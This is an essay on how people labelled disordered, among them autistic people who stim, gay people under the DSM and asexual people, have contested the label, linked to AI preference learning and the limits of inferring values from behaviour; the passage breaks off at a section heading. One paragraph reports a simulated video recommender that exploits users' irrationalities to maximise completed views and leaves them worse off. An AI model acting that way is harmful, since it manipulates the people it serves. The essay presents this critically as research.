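# How people labelled disordered or irrational have overturned the label, and how much their own word should count

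## Why behaviour alone cannot show whether a choice is a mistake

Doctors, psychologists and the wider public have often classed a trait, belief or choice as a disorder when the people concerned disagreed. Some of those people later changed the classification by describing their own lives, taking part in research and organising, and in several cases professional or public opinion came to accept their view, wholly or in part. In other cases their testimony misled or made no difference. How much such testimony should count is an old question in medicine and law, and it is now a technical question in AI as well. Researchers want to build systems, called value learners, that infer what people want from what they do and say. These systems have to decide whether an unusual choice expresses a value or results from a mistake.

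### Two readings of one behaviour

Suppose a man rocks back and forth and flaps his hands several times a day. One interpretation is that something has gone wrong with him. Repetitive movements like these are among the core features clinicians use to diagnose autism, and many therapies aim to reduce them. The other interpretation is that he rocks because he likes to, or because it helps.

Kapp, Steward and colleagues (2019), in *‘People should be allowed to do what they like’*, asked 31 autistic adults in England about such movements, which many autistic people call stimming. Most described them as comfortable or calming. Many said the movements began unintentionally, yet nobody consistently disliked the movements themselves, as opposed to other people's reactions. One man explained that rotating his wrist gave his thoughts a rhythm, so that they did not all arrive at once. Several people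 flapped their hands both when happy and when distressed, and two could describe the difference, with arms out and hands open in good moods and arms lower and closer to the body in bad ones. An observer who knew this could learn to tell their moods from their flapping, but would still not know whether flapping was a mistake. The study is enough to make the benign reading a serious candidate, but it is weak evidence of how common that reading is among autistic people at large, because the sample is small and everyone in it could take part in an interview or a group discussion.

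The first reading is a pathology verdict, meaning a judgement by a profession or by general opinion that a trait, belief or choice is a disorder or a failure of reason, not a preference. Committees of the American Psychiatric Association issue such verdicts about whole categories in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), as does the World Health Organization in the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Clinicians then apply the categories to individuals. Parents, teachers and employers make similar judgements informally.

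Judging a behaviour to be disordered can lead therapists to try to stop it. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a guide for behaviour therapists, describes how practitioners tried to reduce rocking and flapping so that autistic people would look more "normal" and escape stigma, though the movements may have been helping them to regulate themselves. In an online survey of 100 autistic adults, which Kapp and colleagues later set out to extend, 80% said they generally or sometimes enjoyed stimming, and 72% said someone had told them not to do it. In law, a diagnosis can also count towards a finding that a person is unable to make a decision, or towards treatment without consent.

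Judging a choice by behaviour alone can also make others less likely to believe the person. *Towards a concept of embodied autonomy* describes an invented case in which a 22-year-old autistic man sees a doctor about a minor skin infection. He can understand and weigh medical information under the right conditions, but the waiting room is noisy and the doctor is running 45 minutes late. He is already flapping one arm as the doctor hurries through the diagnosis and recommends antibiotics. When the doctor presses him for an answer, he keeps flapping and starts to click his tongue. The flapping might mean that he cannot decide, or only that he cannot decide while someone hurries him. A doctor who assumes he simply cannot decide will give less credit to whatever he says next, including anything he says about the flapping.

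### Planners and reward functions

Closer observation cannot settle which reading is right, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. Their model of a person has two parts. The reward function, R, specifies how much each outcome is worth to the person. The planner, p, turns what the person wants into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's errors and biases. The output is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function are a candidate explanation of the person if together they produce the observed policy, that is, if p(R) = π.

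Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, so more watching would add nothing. The observer still has one equation with two unknowns, the planner and the reward function. For any reward function, some planner satisfies the equation, because a planner can output π regardless of which reward function it receives. So the man who rocks may love rocking and be good at getting what he loves, or hate it and be unable to stop, or care only about stamps and be very bad at collecting them.

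A system that acts on its guess about a person's reward function could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the best outcome available and the one achieved. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Observation has not ruled out any reward function, so that one could be the true one.

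Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper arguing that choosing the simplest theory does not work here, although scientists always have more than one theory that fits the data and choose among them that way. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question, and give three degenerate pairs that are very simple by this measure.

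In the indifferent pair, every outcome is worth the same to the person and the planner is simply a record of what he does, so he rocks without preferring it to anything else. In the fully rational pair, the reward function gives a point for whatever he in fact does in each situation and nothing for anything else, and the planner always chooses the action that earns the point. Everything he does is then exactly what he wanted, including the things he bitterly regrets. In the fully anti-rational pair, he loses a point for each thing he does and the planner always picks the worst option, which means he hates rocking and everything else he has ever done.

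Nobody believes any of these degenerate pairs, but they are all close to the simplest that could fit the behaviour. Running a fitting pair's planner on its reward function reproduces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and each degenerate pair takes only a few extra lines of code to build from the policy. A believable account is more complex because it must specify how strong each bias is and where it operates. For instance, it must explain why hearing an irrelevant number beforehand shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

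Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that believable accounts are more complex, but they do not prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true account is short. The theorem covers languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code.

The sign problem remains even if the conjecture is wrong. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any believable pair produces a new pair that predicts the same behaviour, is about as simple, and attributes exactly the opposite values to the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and be trusting the odds, or she may want to lose in order to flatter her opponent, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. They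 grant that in practice one could find out by watching her in other games, but only because observers bring many assumptions about people with them.

Changes in behaviour are no easier to interpret. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it presses another. The switch may have overridden what the agent wanted, as coercive brain surgery would, removed a constraint that had kept it from what it wanted all along, or changed its tastes. Suppose the man stops flapping after a course of therapy. His therapist may take this change as evidence that he has been freed from a compulsion, while an autistic activist may take the same change as evidence that he has learned to suppress something he needs.

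One reader of that post objected that the theorem matters less than it seems, because common sense supplies plenty of constraints. A man who picks up a kitchen knife makes a sandwich and does not stab himself, which is enough to rule out the anti-rational pair. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurdity is easy to exclude, but replied that vast numbers of wrong reward functions remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that anyone who adds enough examples to exclude them all has in effect written the right one by hand. The two did not settle how far a few constraints would go. Their disagreement hardly matters for the man who rocks, because both of the readings anyone takes seriously treat him as a mostly competent person with recognisable wants, and making a sandwich is consistent with both.

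### Taking the missing assumption from shared judgement

An observer needs a normative assumption to separate a person's values from their mistakes, and behaviour cannot supply it. With such an assumption, inference becomes possible again. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) begin with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that assumes choices are roughly optimal will conclude that this person values smoking. They instead built a specific weakness into their model, a tendency to overvalue whatever is close at hand, and had it estimate the weakness and the preferences together. When a simulated diner ate at a doughnut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian café on one, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. The same model without the weakness inferred a preference for doughnuts.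 When the researchers showed 120 people similar trips, along with earlier evidence that the diner liked the café, the participants also favoured explanations based on temptation.

This is encouraging, but the model could find that type of mistake only because its designers had included it. A system will infer that the rocking man likes rocking unless its designer has listed compulsion among the possible mistakes, in which case it may infer compulsion instead.

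Armstrong and Mindermann propose looking to people for the assumptions. Humans regularly judge one another irrational and often agree, which by the theorem they could not do from observation alone, so they must already share some assumptions. The blog post *Normative assumptions* tries to identify some of these. If a random number raises what someone will pay, nearly everyone calls it a bias. If a compliment from the seller raises it, opinion is less clear. If the whole exchange, including the compliment, will be broadcast, paying more looks quite reasonable. The behaviour changes in the same way each time, but people judge it differently because they think some circumstances ought to matter and others ought not. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare such assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. Some are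 so obvious that programmers may add them without noticing when they correct apparent errors in the data.

Gorman and Armstrong warn that a system trained on behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values, though their main concern is that a system with information about people's irrationalities can exploit them. In their simulation of a video recommender, a system with full information about its users, designed only to maximise completed views, got about 77% of videos watched to the end and left users worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the videos users would most enjoy got 46% watched to the end and left users better off. A mistaken verdict of pathology makes the opposite error, treating a value as an irrationality. The simulation cannot help with that error because its designers had sorted the features of each video into preferences and irrationalities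 before it ran. In the case of the man who rocks, people disagree about how to do that sorting.

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, goes further and holds that "this person has these preferences" is always an interpretation, never a fact about the world, and that humans mistake it for a fact because they share it by instinct. One can accept the theorem without accepting this, because there may be a fact about whether the man likes rocking, even if his behaviour is not enough to establish it.

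Shared judgement has sometimes been wrong about whole groups. American psychiatry, for example, classed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. Agreement among judges is strong evidence when they err independently, but Armstrong and Mindermann explain the agreement by common assumptions that nobody learned from observation, and people who share an assumption will share its errors. The errors may also run in a predictable direction. According to *Normative assumptions*, people tend to class small, isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions that someone could lose without changing who they are. A preference that most people don't share, and can't connect with anything in their own lives, will look isolated to them whatever part it plays in the life of the person who has it.

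Welfare economists face a similar difficulty. Some treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the distortion. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this practice for picturing a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. An economist who reconstructs choices this way has to decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the shell.

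### What a speaker can claim

Asking the man whether he likes rocking does not settle the question, because speech is also behaviour and so already part of the policy. He might say "I like it" because he does, or because he is lying or deceiving himself. First-person testimony, what people say about their own experience, wishes and condition, is the evidence people have most often set aside when judging others pathological. But it helps only if we also assume that it carries information, and how to write that assumption into a formal model is a separate problem. People's accounts of themselves are also not perfectly stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that the order of survey questions changes how people describe their own values, and that some people revise their view of which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Letting somebody else decide does not avoid these problems,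 because the assessor's judgement is also a human statement, with biases of its own.

A speaker's authority depends on what the testimony is about. He may be saying what an experience is like, what he wants on reflection, what causes his condition or his suffering, or what other people with the same label are like. This division is the report's own, not a standard one in psychiatry or machine learning.

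A man who says that rotating his wrist steadies his thoughts may describe the experience badly or misremember it, but no clinician is better placed to report it. He also has a strong claim to know what he wants, though a weaker one, because reflection can change his answer and because people sometimes adjust their wants to the few options they have. Many of the adults whom Kapp and colleagues interviewed experienced their movements as involuntary but did not want to be rid of them, so a report that "I can't help it" does not show whether the speaker wants to stop.

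An autistic man who stims has useful evidence about the causes of his stimming, but no special access to them. Participants in the same study commonly traced their stimming to sensory overload. Researchers should listen because participants know when it starts and what was happening just before, but the mechanism might still be something else. He is also only one of many people with the label. Kapp and colleagues suggest that autistic adults may understand one another better than non-autistic people understand them. If so, his opinion about other autistic people should count for more than a non-autistic stranger's, but it is still weak evidence about an autistic person who does not speak and who bangs his head against a wall.

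## Homosexuality and the American Psychiatric Association, 1957 to 1987

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) listed homosexuality as a disorder in the first edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM, in 1952, and kept it in the manual until December 1973. Gay men and lesbians who objected could speak from their own lives, but the diagnosis was a claim about all gay people. Psychiatrists believed their patients showed what gay people in general were like, and much of the dispute was about whether that was true.

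### A verdict drawn from patients

The APA first classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" and then, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". In *Out of DSM*, Drescher (2015) traces the thinking of the period to psychoanalysts such as Sandor Rado, who held that gay people avoided the other sex out of a phobia caused by inadequate parenting. Clinicians supported such theories with case reports on their own patients, and some researchers studied prisoners. Irving Bieber, later a leading opponent of the 1973 change, collected questionnaires from 77 psychiatrists, according to an EBSCO reference article, so his information about gay men also came from doctors.

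Judd Marmor, a psychoanalyst who came to reject the diagnosis, objected in a 1965 book that psychiatrists who judge a group by the members they treat will find it disturbed whatever the group is like. If only seriously troubled gay men see a psychiatrist, every gay man he treats will be seriously troubled, whether such men make up 1 percent of all gay men or 90 percent. As Marmor recalled in an interview for Making Gay History's *Dismantling a Diagnosis* (2023), a podcast built on oral histories, the same method would have forced his colleagues to conclude that all heterosexuals were mentally disturbed.

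Psychiatrists did not conclude from their heterosexual patients that heterosexuality was a disorder, presumably because they also knew heterosexuals as friends, colleagues and relatives. They knew gay people in those ways too, but usually without realising it, since a gay person who came out could lose a job or face prosecution. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who later drafted the change to the diagnosis, had never met an openly gay person before 1972, according to *A Shrink Walks into a Gay Tiki Bar…* (Hond, 2026). The diagnosis was one reason coming out was dangerous, so it helped hide the people whose lives would have been evidence against it.

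Researchers outside psychiatry studied people who were not patients. In Alfred Kinsey's 1948 survey, 37% of the men reported at least one homosexual experience, though researchers now think some of his other figures were much too high. The anthropologist Clellan Ford and the psychologist Frank Beach showed in 1951 that many cultures accepted homosexual behaviour. These findings undercut the belief that homosexuality was extremely rare, but they did not settle whether it was a disorder, since many disorders are common. Nobody had yet compared the mental health of gay and heterosexual people outside treatment.

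### Hooker's thirty pairs

*The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (Hooker, 1957) compared 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men. Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist in Los Angeles, did the study because a gay friend, Sam From, told her it was her scientific duty to study people like him. She found the gay men through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation whose members volunteered and recruited their friends. Community leaders referred the heterosexual men and vouched for them as well adjusted. Hooker excluded anyone in therapy, as well as five candidates from each group who seemed considerably disturbed. She then paired each gay man with a heterosexual man of similar age, education and IQ.

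All 60 men took three projective tests, in which a clinician infers personality from a person's responses to ambiguous material. In the Rorschach test, they said what they saw in inkblots. In another test, they told stories about pictures. In the third, they placed figures of their choice in scenes and told stories about those scenes. Hooker included the Rorschach partly because clinicians were using it to diagnose homosexuality.

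Two Rorschach experts read the 60 inkblot records in random order, knowing only each man's age. They rated his adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted), with 3 as the average for the whole population. One expert rated 22 of the gay men and 23 of the heterosexual men average or better, and the other rated 22 and 19 average or better. For a third expert, who read the stories, the figures were 24 and 26. None of these differences was statistically significant.

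Hooker then showed the two Rorschach judges each matched pair and asked them to pick out the gay man. One judge got 17 of the 30 pairs right and the other got 18. Someone tossing a coin would get 15 right on average, and 18 or more nearly one time in five. "I just have to guess," one judge said. Both judges were right about the same 12 pairs, which suggests that some records carried recognisable signs, but they were both wrong about another seven.

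The study has weaknesses. The two Rorschach judges gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men, and a test this unreliable tends to make any two groups look alike. The third judge often knew who was gay, because most of the gay men told at least one openly homosexual story. Hooker had also screened out disturbed candidates, so her figures don't measure how common disturbance was among gay men in general.

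Hooker was testing the view, which she quoted from a 1955 report by a psychiatric body, that persistent homosexual behaviour in an adult was "a symptom of a severe emotional disorder". Because this is a claim about every case, even a sample biased towards healthy men could refute it. "All we need is a single case in which the answer is negative," she wrote. She granted that a determined critic could still argue that the pathology was confined to a man's sexual life, where inkblot tests would not reveal it, or that homosexuality was itself the symptom. No test score could refute that last position, because it is a normative assumption about what counts as healthy.

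The third judge's readings also hint at how the label affected clinical judgement. For half of the men, he read the two sets of stories separately, without knowing which sets belonged together. One man, a ceramics worker who had lived with a male partner for about six years, mentioned homosexuality in the first set. The judge found him "somewhat schizoid" and "a little guilty", and rated him 3. From the second set, which contained no homosexual stories, the judge described a very healthy man, a good husband and father, and rated him "a 2 for sure". Blind judging is meant to prevent this kind of gap, but this is only one man and the two tests differ, so the gap may have other causes.

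Hooker's research depended on men willing to tell her that they were gay. No one could draw a random sample of a population in hiding, and the men who came forward had reason to be afraid. One had lost his career as a college teacher within minutes after police caught him with another man in circumstances they thought suspicious. Hooker tested the men at her own home to protect their anonymity, according to Feminist Voices' *Evelyn Gentry Hooker*.

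Hooker did no such study of lesbians. When some of them asked her why, she answered that the men had asked her to study them and the women had not. But Billye Talmadge, a member of the lesbian organisation Daughters of Bilitis, recalled in her interview for Making Gay History that Hooker had told them such a study would end her career.

### From deference to protest

By Drescher's account, most American psychiatrists ignored this research for more than a decade. Gay people disagreed among themselves about the diagnosis. According to *The lasting legacy of Dr Anonymous* (Anderson-Smith, 2018), many had welcomed it in the 1950s because it seemed better to be ill than criminal, and because an illness might have a cure. The Mattachine Society invited psychiatrists who considered its members sick to speak to them. If a psychiatrist had asked gay people about the diagnosis in 1955, some would have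 agreed with it, but their agreement would have been weak evidence for it because they had learned the theory from his profession.

Frank Kameny, an astronomer, lost his job with the Army Map Service in 1957 because he was gay. He argued that the burden of proof lay with those who called gay people sick, and that until someone produced valid evidence, gay people should consider themselves healthy. When a member of the Daughters of Bilitis objected that no one would listen, Kameny replied that they would then have lost nothing. Those he persuaded included Barbara Gittings, who edited the organisation's magazine.

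Kameny liked to say that gay people were the experts on themselves. This goes too far as a claim about gay people in general, but he also had an argument about method, complaining in a 1971 letter to *Psychiatric News* that the sickness theory rested on "poor science" (quoted in *Psychiatric News*, *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM*, 2019). Activists who shared his view brought the newer sex research to the APA's attention.

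Feminists and gay activists got the APA's attention in 1970 by breaking into a session on behaviour therapy at its annual meeting in San Francisco. Some therapists were then using electric shocks to treat homosexuality. The organisers responded by inviting gay speakers to a panel the next year, called "Lifestyles of Non-Patient Homosexuals". Gittings remembered this as the first time the association had conceded that some gay people were not patients.

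Before the 1972 meeting in Dallas, Gittings's partner Kay Lahusen pointed out that the planned panel had psychiatrists and gay people but no gay psychiatrists. Gittings spent months looking for one. John Fryer, who had already lost two posts over his sexuality, agreed to speak if he could hide his identity. He appeared as Dr H. Anonymous, in a distorted rubber mask and a wig, with a microphone that disguised his voice. He told the audience that he was a homosexual and a psychiatrist, and that he could be any one of more than 200 at the convention. Gittings then read out statements from other gay psychiatrists who would not appear even in disguise.

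Fryer's speech was one man's account, so it was weak evidence about the mental health of gay people in general, but it was much stronger evidence against the belief that clinicians had already seen what gay people were like. If Fryer was telling the truth, his listeners had worked alongside gay colleagues for years without noticing anything wrong with them. His need to wear a mask explained why they had not known those colleagues were gay.

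### Gold, Spitzer and the bar in Honolulu

Later in 1972 activists shouted down a symposium on the treatment of homosexuality that Spitzer had organised in New York. Spitzer complained to one of them, a journalist named Ronald Gold. Gold soon discovered that Spitzer sat on the APA's nomenclature committee, which maintained the DSM. Gold got himself and two other activists a hearing with the committee, where they argued that much of the discrimination against gay people followed directly from the diagnosis. Spitzer then arranged a public debate for the annual meeting in Honolulu in May 1973.

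In his speech, "Stop It, You're Making Me Sick", Gold told the psychiatrists that the worst thing about their diagnosis was that gay people believed it, and that "nothing makes you sick like believing that you're sick". Bieber and Charles Socarides, the psychoanalysts who opposed him on the platform, thought that homosexuality itself made patients unhappy, and the patients' unhappiness was consistent with both explanations.

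Afterwards Gold took Spitzer to a bar where gay members of the APA were holding their secret annual party. Spitzer had doubted there were any gay psychiatrists, but he recognised several prominent ones. A tearful army psychiatrist in uniform embraced Gold and said the speech had given him the courage to enter a gay bar for the first time. Spitzer and Gold drafted a resolution that night. Many years later Spitzer said he would like to think scientific logic had played a part in his change of mind, but that a large part of it was "just feeling that they were right".

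### The definition and the votes

Spitzer still needed an argument his colleagues could accept, and he set it out in the paper that became the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). He looked for what the other disorders in the manual had in common and concluded that they regularly caused either distress or a general impairment in functioning. This was an early form of the distress criterion. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality did not qualify. If failing to function heterosexually were enough to make a condition a disorder, he wrote, psychiatrists would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism and male chauvinism.

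He wrote that removing the diagnosis did not mean calling homosexuality "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, think this limited claim allowed psychiatrists with quite different opinions of homosexuality to agree on the change.

The APA's Assembly approved the proposal in November 1973. The trustees approved it on 15 December, with 13 votes in favour, two abstentions and four members absent. They also adopted the *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (1973), which declared that homosexuality in itself implied "no impairment in judgment, stability, reliability". Until then, employers and officials could cite the diagnosis as a reason to doubt a gay person's competence, and therefore their word.

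Socarides and Bieber gathered about 200 signatures and forced a referendum of the whole membership. Schmeck (1974), in *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals*, reported 5,854 votes for the trustees' decision, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions. The votes in favour were 58% of the total, the figure histories usually give, or about 61% excluding abstentions. By Schmeck's figures, about half of the roughly 20,000 members voted, though Socarides later claimed that only a quarter of those eligible had done so.

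The trustees had replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people attracted to their own sex who were disturbed by this, in conflict with it or wished to change it. Whether a gay man had a disorder now depended largely on what he said about himself. He could escape the diagnosis by saying he was content, but he could still receive it if his family and church had taught him to hate his desires.

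Spitzer acknowledged that psychiatrists disagreed about whether such distress came from inner conflict or from social pressure. He also asserted that treatment could change the orientation of many people who wanted to change, although no one had properly verified this. Decades later he conducted a study of people who said they had changed, but he eventually disowned it.

In 1980 the APA renamed the category "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality at odds with what the person wants to be. Critics asked whether black people unhappy about their race, or short people unhappy about their height, were also mentally ill. The analogy is good, since a person can want to lose a trait mainly because others punish it. The APA dropped the category in 1987.

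### Whether politics beat science

Socarides called the trustees' ruling "the medical hoax of the century" in Time's *An Instant Cure*. Many psychiatrists agreed with him, according to Ronald Bayer's *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1981), the standard history. They thought the decision was unsound, politically motivated and a concession to a mob, according to Zachar and Kendler's summary of Bayer and Socarides.

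The chronology gives the charge some support. The trustees voted 16 years after Hooker's paper appeared but only three years after the first disruption in San Francisco. Zachar and Kendler accept that no single discovery prompted the change. Gittings denied that activists had strong-armed the psychiatrists, though she readily called the decision political. She thought the label had never been scientific.

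However, this only explains why psychiatrists looked at the evidence when they did. The old verdict rested on evidence from patients, which would have been just as weak if no one had ever stormed a meeting. Socarides had no better evidence. He told *Time* that evolution had programmed male and female to mate with each other, but by that reasoning celibacy would be a disorder too.

The reformers needed to show only that many gay people were well, because their opponents held that homosexuality was always pathological. Critics could fairly object that the reformers also relied on selected people. Hooker's volunteers came from a gay organisation, and the gay people Spitzer met were confident activists and successful doctors, who were no more typical than patients were. This would be a serious objection if the reformers had needed to show that gay people were on average as healthy as anyone else.

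A psychoanalyst who heard a gay man say that he was happy could put it down to denial. He could not dismiss Hooker's data in the same way, because they showed that fellow experts had failed to tell gay men from heterosexual ones. Her comparison relied on the participants' word for little more than their orientation.

Spitzer's definition, however, required knowing whether a man was satisfied with being gay. Inkblot tests could not show this, so gay people had to tell psychiatrists themselves. Their testimony also made psychiatrists notice research they had been ignoring, and showed them what the diagnosis was doing to people outside the clinic.

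Spitzer had to propose that a disorder must involve distress or impairment, and his colleagues had to accept it, because neither data nor testimony could establish it. In *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), he argued that the remaining disagreement was over a value judgement about heterosexuality.

### Winning by claiming health

The campaign had a downside for other people with psychiatric diagnoses. In *Queer History, Mad History, and the Politics of Health*, Kunzel (2017) argues that many activists won by insisting that gay people were healthy, which meant distancing themselves from people who were not. Even the title of the 1971 panel made this distinction, with the phrase "non-patient homosexuals". Some activists described gay people in treatment as self-hating relics of an earlier time. The argument from biased samples encouraged this distancing, because it was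 a reason for psychiatrists to set the patients aside and look at everyone else.

Activists' insistence that gay people were healthy was also hard to reconcile with Gold's complaint that psychiatry was making them ill. Kunzel quotes the historian Abram Lewis, who observed that activists ended up arguing that gay people were "uniquely impervious to their own oppression".

Kameny had made the choice knowingly. In 1965 he wrote that, rightly or wrongly, people were prejudiced against the mentally ill and employers would not hire them. If the sickness label stood, gay people would have to fight that prejudice as well as the one against homosexuals, and "one such battle is quite enough". It is hard to blame him, since he had few resources and believed the label was false. But his argument did not help people whose diagnosis was correct and who still wanted to be believed or left alone.

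In his 1973 paper, Spitzer added in brackets that he did not mean to justify the irrational denial of civil rights to people with true psychiatric disorders. But the trustees' statement on judgement and reliability covered only gay people.

Other activists of the period rejected psychiatric authority altogether, and some former patients regarded the gay campaign as a model. The Oskar Diethelm Library's *Gay Liberation and the APA* describes a fundraising letter for a demonstration against the APA that critics of psychiatric treatment were planning for 1984 in Los Angeles. The letter cited the gay protests as a precedent. Kameny did not see himself as part of that movement, and wrote in 2006, "Antipsychiatry I am not."

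## Asexuality, consensual kink and gender incongruence in the revised manuals

Spitzer's distress criterion outlasted the dispute for which he wrote it. In its later form, a trait counts as a disorder only if it causes the person significant distress or impairment. This protects people who are unusual but content. It works less well for people who are unhappy because, like the diagnosis of "ego-dystonic homosexuality", it doesn't separate distress caused by a trait from distress caused by the way others treat those who have it. A woman with no interest in sex may be miserable because she misses wanting it, or because her husband is threatening to leave and her friends keep telling her something is wrong with her.

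No clinician can test whether a patient would still be unhappy if nobody disapproved of her, and she may not know herself. The people revising the DSM and the ICD faced this problem again with asexual people, people who practise fetishism or consensual sadomasochism, and transgender people, and they dealt with it differently in each case.

### Asexuality and the word that cancels a diagnosis

Asexual people feel little or no sexual attraction to others. Until 2013 the DSM contained a diagnosis that could fit them, hypoactive sexual desire disorder (HSDD), which required low desire and either marked distress or "interpersonal difficulties". A contented person could therefore qualify because a partner was upset. David Jay, who founded the online Asexual Visibility and Education Network (AVEN) in 2001, said in Scientific American's *Asexuality Is Finally Breaking Free from Medical Stigma* that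 the person in a couple "who didn't like sex enough had the disorder".

In 2008, while the American Psychiatric Association was preparing the fifth edition of the manual, AVEN members formed a task force. According to Ace Week's *Asexuality was Considered a Disorder?!* (2020), its five members wrote a 78-page report combining a research review with personal statements and interviews with psychologists. In 2009 they sent it to the chair of the group revising the sexual dysfunctions. Social Text's *Happy Asexual Meets DSM* describes the report as more moderate than the feminist campaigns of the time, which largely rejected medical treatment for low desire. AVEN accepted that low desire distresses some people and that treatment might help them. It asked the association to recognise attraction to neither sex as a sexual orientation.

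The psychologist Lori Brotto sat on the committee that received AVEN's report. In her own research she had compared people who called themselves asexual with people who did not and who had a diagnosis of HSDD, and had consistently found differences in behaviour, experience and physiological response. A difference in distress would prove little, because distress could count towards an HSDD diagnosis. Differences in physiological response are better evidence, since neither group was defined by them. Brotto found that the report agreed with what she was already learning, so it is hard to know how much the report changed by itself.

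Brotto and her colleague Morag Yule later reviewed a decade of research, and Psychology Today's *Asexuality Is a Sexual Orientation, Not a Sexual Dysfunction* summarises their review. Asexual people generally said they had always felt this way, which counts against the theory that they were reacting to a trauma. They also differed statistically from other people in handedness and birth order, as some other orientation groups do. The evidence that asexuality is stable over time was weaker. In one study, 25 adolescents reported no sexual attraction, but their later answers were only weakly consistent with this. Some studies found more anxiety among asexual people, which Brotto and Yule thought was probably due to prejudice. They concluded that there was "modest support" for calling asexuality an orientation.

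The DSM-5, published in 2013, dropped the clause about interpersonal difficulties and replaced HSDD with separate diagnoses for women and men. A clinician should not diagnose a woman if her lifelong lack of desire is "better explained by one's self-identification as 'asexual'", and there is a similar sentence for men. The wording is odd, because calling oneself asexual no more explains a lack of desire than calling oneself left-handed explains which hand one writes with. In practice, a patient can rule out the diagnosis by saying that she is asexual, provided the description fits, and the clinician need not work out where her distress comes from.

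Deferring to her this far is reasonable, because she is reporting what she feels and wants, and she can still ask for help if she changes her mind. But only people who know the word "asexual" can use this veto. Asexuality Archive's *Maybe I'm Not Really Asexual Because It Might Be A Disorder* asks, "Why should a diagnosis depend on your vocabulary?" If two women have the same history, the same lack of desire and the same unhappiness about it, but one has found an asexual forum and now calls herself asexual, only the other has a disorder. Women who don't know the word are also more likely to be unhappy, since nobody has told them that there are others like them. Their doctors may not know about the exclusion either, because it is in the manual's explanatory text, and the abridged desk edition prints only the diagnostic criteria.

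People may know the word "asexuality" without recognising it in themselves. Megan Carroll, now a sociologist in California, began looking for a medical explanation of her lack of desire when she was 18. Over the next 12 years she saw several therapists, psychiatrists and physicians and tried different antidepressants, one of which made her heart race. She had heard of asexuality but never thought it applied to her. Then in 2016 she read an online comment about people who feel attraction only after forming an emotional bond, and realised that the term covered more than she had supposed. She still went on experimenting with her medication for a while. Brotto told Scientific American that some of her clients had needed many months to see how well the description fitted them.

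Carroll's mother, a counsellor, now gives reading on asexuality to clients who express little or no desire for sex, and lets them decide whether it describes them. This partly closes the gap, though a client who trusts her counsellor may take the suggestion as a professional judgement. Asexuality Archive recommends that psychiatrists offer the information but never "diagnose" anyone as asexual.

Clinicians can also ignore what patients tell them. Rowan, a Scottish actor, told a psychosexual therapist at their first appointment that they might not be attracted to anyone. Rowan does not remember the therapist returning to the subject in four sessions, though the therapist did propose a genital examination. The health researcher Shelby Wren surveyed asexual people for a 2020 study. Among those who had come out to a clinician, between 30 and 50 percent reported that a clinician had put their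 asexuality down to a health condition.

The World Health Organization (WHO) took a different approach in the eleventh edition of the ICD. *Disorders related to sexuality and gender identity in the ICD-11* (Reed, Drescher and colleagues, 2016) sets out the proposals of its working group on sexual disorders. Under the draft guidelines, a person who is satisfied with their pattern of sexual activity has no dysfunction, however unusual the pattern, and a partner's stronger desire is not grounds for a diagnosis. This protects someone who has never heard of asexuality only if they are content, and the ICD contains no statement that asexuality is not a disorder.

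The *Asexuality Fact Sheet* (2026) from SAIGE, a counsellors' association, points out that the current American manual, DSM-5-TR, keeps the exclusion for the two low-desire diagnoses but has no equivalent for "other specified" or "unspecified" sexual dysfunction. Both require significant distress, but a clinician who overlooks stigma as the cause of that distress could still give an asexual patient one of these diagnoses instead.

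Some asexual writers think the task force asked for the wrong thing. Chasin (2013), in *Reconsidering Asexuality*, objects that it separated people whom psychiatrists should accept as asexual from people who remain "legitimate" subjects of treatment for low desire, and left the diagnosis unchallenged. Gay activists had left psychiatric patients behind in much the same way. AVEN could reply, correctly, that some people miss their desire and want it back. But the DSM-5 separates people partly by whether they call themselves asexual, not by whether they miss their desire.

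### Fetishism, sadomasochism and the people in Norway

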